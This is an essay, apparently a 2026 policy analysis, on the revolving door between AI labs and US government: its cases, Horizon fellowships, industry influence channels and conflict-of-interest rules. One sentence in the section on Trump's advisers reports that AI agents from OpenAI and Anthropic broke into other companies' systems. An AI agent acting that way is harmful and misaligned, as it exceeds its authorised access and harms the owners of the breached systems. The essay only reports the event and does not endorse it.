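Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, followed 27 former federal chief AI officers, whether or not they joined the industry, and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This is evidence against the idea that a senior AI post routinely turns public servants into industry employees. But the sample is small, and these officers mostly manage their own agency's use of AI, so they might favour a supplier when buying software but don't write the rules for labs.

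Greg Barbaccia's career fits that pattern. He left his post as federal chief information officer in July 2026 to return to Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). He had already worked in the industry, so government service didn't lead him into it. But an official who expects to return to a particular company has a more definite reason to favour it than one who might work anywhere.

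### Moves in and out of the Trump administration

The labs have also hired Republicans. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). In September it hired Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, to run its strategy on computing power. By October OpenAI had hired at least three people from Trump's administrations, according to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). One was Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the National Cyber Director.

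Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gave Eastmoney several reasons for this. The labs know that the administration can hurt them through procurement, export controls and supply-chain rules, and they learned from Anthropic's troubles that good relations help. Officials may see a chance to take part in a historic stock market listing, and those who want to shape AI governance often have more influence inside a lab. If she is right about influence, officials who move to a lab aren't necessarily betraying public service, but government is losing some of the people who care most about AI governance.

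Moves from industry into government have been more conspicuous. Before they joined the White House, David Sacks was a technology investor and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, used to work for the investor Peter Thiel. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) counted 12 executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments among the 13 members of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks wrote most of the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to a Politico report that ExecutiveGov cites.

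This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than a job an official might take years later, because the interests already exist when the official decides. Whether it is capture depends on what Trump would have done with other advisers, since he may have chosen investors because he already wanted light regulation. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026, both Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed his ties to the industry for what they saw as a weak response.

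People usually defend the revolving door by saying that government and industry need each other's knowledge. This defence is most convincing for technical work. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs were recruiting from the intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. Few people outside those agencies know how to do this, and the public gains if a hostile state can't steal a powerful model. The defence is weaker when a company hires someone to lobby their former colleagues.

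### Influence that doesn't depend on hiring

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry influences regulation in the United States. The experts feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
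| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The numbers show in how many interviews each channel came up, not how well it works. Still, the revolving door's absence from the six is striking. If these experts are right, banning officials from joining labs would leave most of the industry's influence in place.

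The interviews also suggest that people who work outside government and the labs face the same problem. Ten of the 17 interviewees raised academic capture, in which industry shapes what researchers study or conclude. Think tanks that need donors and access to companies face similar pressure. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials can get advice from people outside industry.

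The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers there and at three other universities found 27 known patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events. The patterns are similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that companies try these methods, but much weaker evidence that the methods change the law.

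The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to showing an effect. More than a thousand people and organisations took part. Near the end, critics complained that several American companies had privileged access and too much influence on the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues report the complaint, though their source is an article that Oueslati himself co-wrote. Meta refused to sign the finished code, so evidently not all the companies got what they wanted.

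### Ball's case against a central AI regulator

Before he joined the White House, Dean Ball argued in a 2025 paper that the risk of capture was a reason not to create a single government regulator for AI. He drew on public choice economics, which treats regulators, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. Companies know more about their technology than officials do, so officials tend to defer to them, even when no one is corrupt.

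Ball was even more worried about other industries. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and banks, which are among the most powerful lobbies in the country. A central regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They could, for instance, demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thought that elected legislators should settle such disputes openly. For safety, he proposed competing private bodies that the government would license and oversee. Labs that chose to join one and met its standards would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

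The point about other industries is a good one, and critics who look only at the labs tend to miss it. But moving the decisions to Congress wouldn't remove the pressure, since the best evidence that lobbyists sell access comes from the Senate. Private regulators would also have a reason to be lenient if labs could choose who oversees them. Ball included safeguards against this, and he conceded that special interests would be a problem under any system. His argument is therefore a better case for spreading power among several institutions than for making some of them private.

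Ball later joined OpenAI, shortly before the company's planned stock market listing, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. He had published his case against a central regulator more than a year earlier, so OpenAI more likely chose someone whose views it could accept than made a bargain with him over his work in government. Companies can benefit from the revolving door without changing anyone's mind, by giving money and a larger platform to people whose views they already accept.

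### An official who joins a lab that favours regulation

Anthropic has supported some AI regulation, whereas most arguments about the revolving door assume that companies want weaker rules. In August 2026 it made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, while it was in disputes with the Pentagon and over export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Cuéllar had worked in the Obama White House and then led a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to CFi.CN's *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026), he had also helped bring about California's SB 53, which Anthropic publicly backed.

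He has gone through the revolving door, though he spent years at a think tank in between. There is no evidence of a conflict of interest, which would require him to have had a stake in Anthropic while he was advising on the law. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could still count as capture under Dal Bó's definition if it affected the result. It counts under the narrower definition only if the law serves Anthropic at the public's expense, for example by burdening smaller rivals. That looks unlikely, since SB 53's main duties fall on developers with high revenues, including Anthropic.

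Support for SB 53 fits both theories about officials' motives, because officials would have backed the bill whether they wanted to please Anthropic or to look tough on AI companies. To tell the motives apart, one would have to find an issue, such as the size of the fines, on which Anthropic wanted a weaker rule than the official would otherwise have chosen, and see which side the official took.

Cultural capture is harder still to rule out. Cuéllar and Anthropic may agree because one persuaded the other, or because they read the same research and reached the same conclusion. That conclusion may be right, but an official who hears mostly from people who share it will have trouble finding out if it's wrong.

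## Whether safety-community staff are trusted in government

Critics distrust officials from the safety community for three reasons. A foundation that helped pay for the job may profit from the official's advice. The official may care more about preventing an AI catastrophe than about the agency's mission. Or the official may still be loyal to a lab where they used to work. Critics often treat these objections as one, but each needs its own evidence and remedy.

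| Objection | Evidence that would support it | Rule that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder may gain | The funder has a stake in a company, and the official worked on decisions that affected its value | Disclose who pays, and keep the official off those decisions |
| The cause may come first | The official skewed tests, withheld findings or ignored instructions to advance the cause | Written duties, supervision and outside review of methods |
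| A former employer may keep the official's loyalty | The official kept shares in the lab, or treated it better than its rivals | Sell the shares, and stay out of the lab's affairs for a set period |

Selling shares doesn't change what a person believes, and people can't recuse themselves from every decision a belief affects when it bears on most of their work. An agency could refuse to hire anyone who worries about catastrophic risk, but that would rule out many of the people who have studied the subject.

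### Horizon's fellows in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the foundation's money. Three senators who led on AI for the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

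Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, with the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices.

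Stretton's description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than the others, whose salaries came from a foundation rather than the industry. Lazzaro (2023) overgeneralized in the same way in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, treating the fellowships as Silicon Valley lobbying from the inside.

This inference is easy to make because the people involved know each other well. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while Dario and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy, according to the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*.

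Even so, the case that the funder stood to gain is weaker than it looks. Critics feared that licensing would protect the largest labs from competition, and OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for it. But Open Philanthropy told Politico that its $30 million for OpenAI was a grant, not an investment. Moskovitz's own money was in Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's co-founders had publicly opposed licensing that June. Moskovitz promised to give away any returns, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity. He won't get richer from it, but the charity could use the money to pay for more fellows, so the stake is still worth disclosing.

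The worry about putting a cause first has more basis. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though they didn't need to hold any particular worldview. Horizon later removed the wording about shared interests from its page on the program. The founders apparently wanted people with that interest, at least at the start.

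Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon has a policy of refusing money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, and said that Open Philanthropy would be one of several funders. But Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The policy also wouldn't exclude a donor who doesn't ask for an outcome because they expect people interested in catastrophic risk to reach the right conclusions unprompted.

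Not all the fellows agree with the donors. Some have published essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One of the Republicans, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour tighter controls on such chips. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. An answer would have been better evidence of influence than funding totals, but the office didn't respond.

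### Paul Christiano's appointment

Critics of Christiano also objected mainly to his links to effective altruism. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had threatened to resign if he joined its new AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. They feared that these links, and his links to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't name anyone who had resigned. Ars Technica later called the story controversial, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

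The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway. By April he was head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But Kaushik understood the scientists' unease, because NIST was known for careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers.

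That is a reasonable worry about method. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI within a year, and said the figure expressed his subjective beliefs rather than coming from a precise model. Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. People who calibrate instruments might well not want to work that way. But such guesses would damage the institute only if they got into its tests. Colleagues who think an AI takeover is fanciful can still check whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

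Christiano stayed on under the Trump administration, so officials appointed by both parties evidently found him useful enough to keep, though his NIST colleagues may have disagreed.

Christiano's return to OpenAI in September 2026, this time as a director of its foundation, raised questions about his loyalty. The Korean outlet fnnews (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting from government to influence regulation. Christiano wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In November he said labs should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

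People who put a company first don't usually talk like that about its research. But someone who already thought he put the cause first would become more suspicious on hearing the same remarks. His recusal at CAISI protects against favouritism towards OpenAI, but it wasn't meant to address his beliefs.

### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Ben Buchanan ran a program on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to the Biden White House and brought Buchanan in on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment to help write AI policy.

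In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about the administration's use of such assignments. He said there were reasonable concerns that AI fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Moskovitz, and also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside. These are two different objections, since a donor to a university centre isn't an AI company, even if he has invested in one.

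The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed it each month. The public therefore paid for his post, unlike those of Horizon's fellows. The remaining link to Moskovitz is indirect. Buchanan was on leave from a Georgetown professorship, and Open Philanthropy had given Georgetown's CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding.

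As evidence that Anthropic benefited, the newspaper cites Buchanan's role in designing limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep in 2025. Such limits do hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But the first of them date from October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, and national security hawks support them because of China's military. The documents show who hired and paid Buchanan, but to show bias, Cruz would need something more specific, such as evidence that Buchanan pressed for a version of the rules that suited Anthropic better than it served security.

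Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every law and ethics rule and reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### David Sacks's charge and Collin Burns's removal

By 2026 the argument had become more partisan. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Two days later David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. He was agreeing with the investor Marc Andreessen, who claimed that Biden officials had planned to confine AI to two or three big companies under government control. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America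 (2026), a conservative campaign group.

Some Biden officials did join Anthropic, though the Revolving Door Project later counted more at OpenAI. But the job someone takes after leaving government is poor evidence of what they did in office. Sacks would need to point to a decision that favoured Anthropic, made by someone who already hoped to work there. By his reasoning, Dean Ball's move to OpenAI would discredit the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan.

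Seven weeks after the post, Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, lost his job as director of CAISI. There are two accounts of what happened.

The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. Its anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House figures hadn't heard about his selection beforehand. In Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while he was still onboarding. The department chose Chris Fall instead.

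The accounts differ on whether Burns had begun the job, but they don't conflict on the motive, because the department didn't give one. His qualifications can't have changed in four days, so the Post's explanation is more plausible, although it relies on anonymous sources.

In a post that Slashdot also quoted, Ball wrote that Burns had moved across the country for the job and given up valuable Anthropic shares. If so, he had already done the main thing an ethics rule would require of someone from a lab. That made no difference, because the White House apparently objected to any association with Anthropic, which had come to look like the other party's lab. Neither account accuses Burns of favouring Anthropic or of having worked for Biden.

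The same thing hurt Anthropic two months later, when the government's export order led it to take its newest models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the company enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a radical Democrat, which made the quarrel worse.

Christiano had closer public ties to effective altruism than Burns did and joined the same institute under Biden, yet he kept a post there under Trump. But he had worked for OpenAI, and he was a technical adviser, while Burns was supposed to be the director. Two cases can't show which difference mattered, but they suggest that the White House cared less about beliefs than about which lab someone came from and how prominent the job was.

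That is awkward for anyone who plans to learn about AI at a lab and then use that knowledge in government. Burns had been at Anthropic since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile MeriTalk cited, and could hardly have known then which lab would be out of favour in April 2026.

### Scarce expertise and concentrated money

The main defence of these appointments is that government has too few people who understand AI. Zwetsloot would prefer agencies and congressional offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them. He hopes that fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. In 2023 Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year and junior ones $70,000. It kept pay low partly to select people who would later accept a government salary. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time, which it probably wouldn't have done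 if it had seen the fellow as someone else's agent.

Congressional offices also say that they supervise fellows closely. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. But the offices with little technical knowledge need fellows most, and they will struggle most to notice when a fellow's technical advice is slanted.

Another defence, which the Washington Examiner itself raises, is that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Buchanan says he has worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, so nobody had to buy that opinion. This is a good answer to a charge of corruption, but donors still have influence because they help decide which sincere people get government jobs.

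Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has so little time for technology that it may legislate once and move on. A fellow who honestly briefs a senator on AI and bioweapons could then crowd out work on bias or privacy without breaking any rule. RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year, replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of harm.

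Defenders also point out that government borrows specialists in other fields the same way. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress place fellows in Congress, and the National Science Foundation relies heavily on borrowed staff. The practice is common, but in AI policy an unusually large share of the money has come from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Their foundations have supported Horizon, CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, so a Senate aide who wants a second opinion on a fellow's advice may well get it from another of their grantees. Banning the fellows would leave the aide with even less advice. Bringing in more funders, or paying for the same posts with public money, would address the problem directly.

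### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain offers a partial contrast. UK AISI survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, even though Politico had claimed in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Hashim writes in *The AI midterms have already begun* that the institute later took its interim director, Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, where he had been in charge of AI.

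Ministers may find it easier to trust specialists from labs and the safety community when someone from the security services is in charge. That would fit Ball's advice to hire people whom agencies already trust. But one appointment is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what British officials think of the colleagues who came from labs.

The American evidence also consists of individual cases, most of which became news because somebody objected. Officials who work well with a Horizon fellow rarely make the news, so the cases probably make distrust look more common than it is. Researchers could ask officials to rate the same advice with and without the name of the adviser's funder or former employer. The difference in ratings would show how much the association reduces trust.
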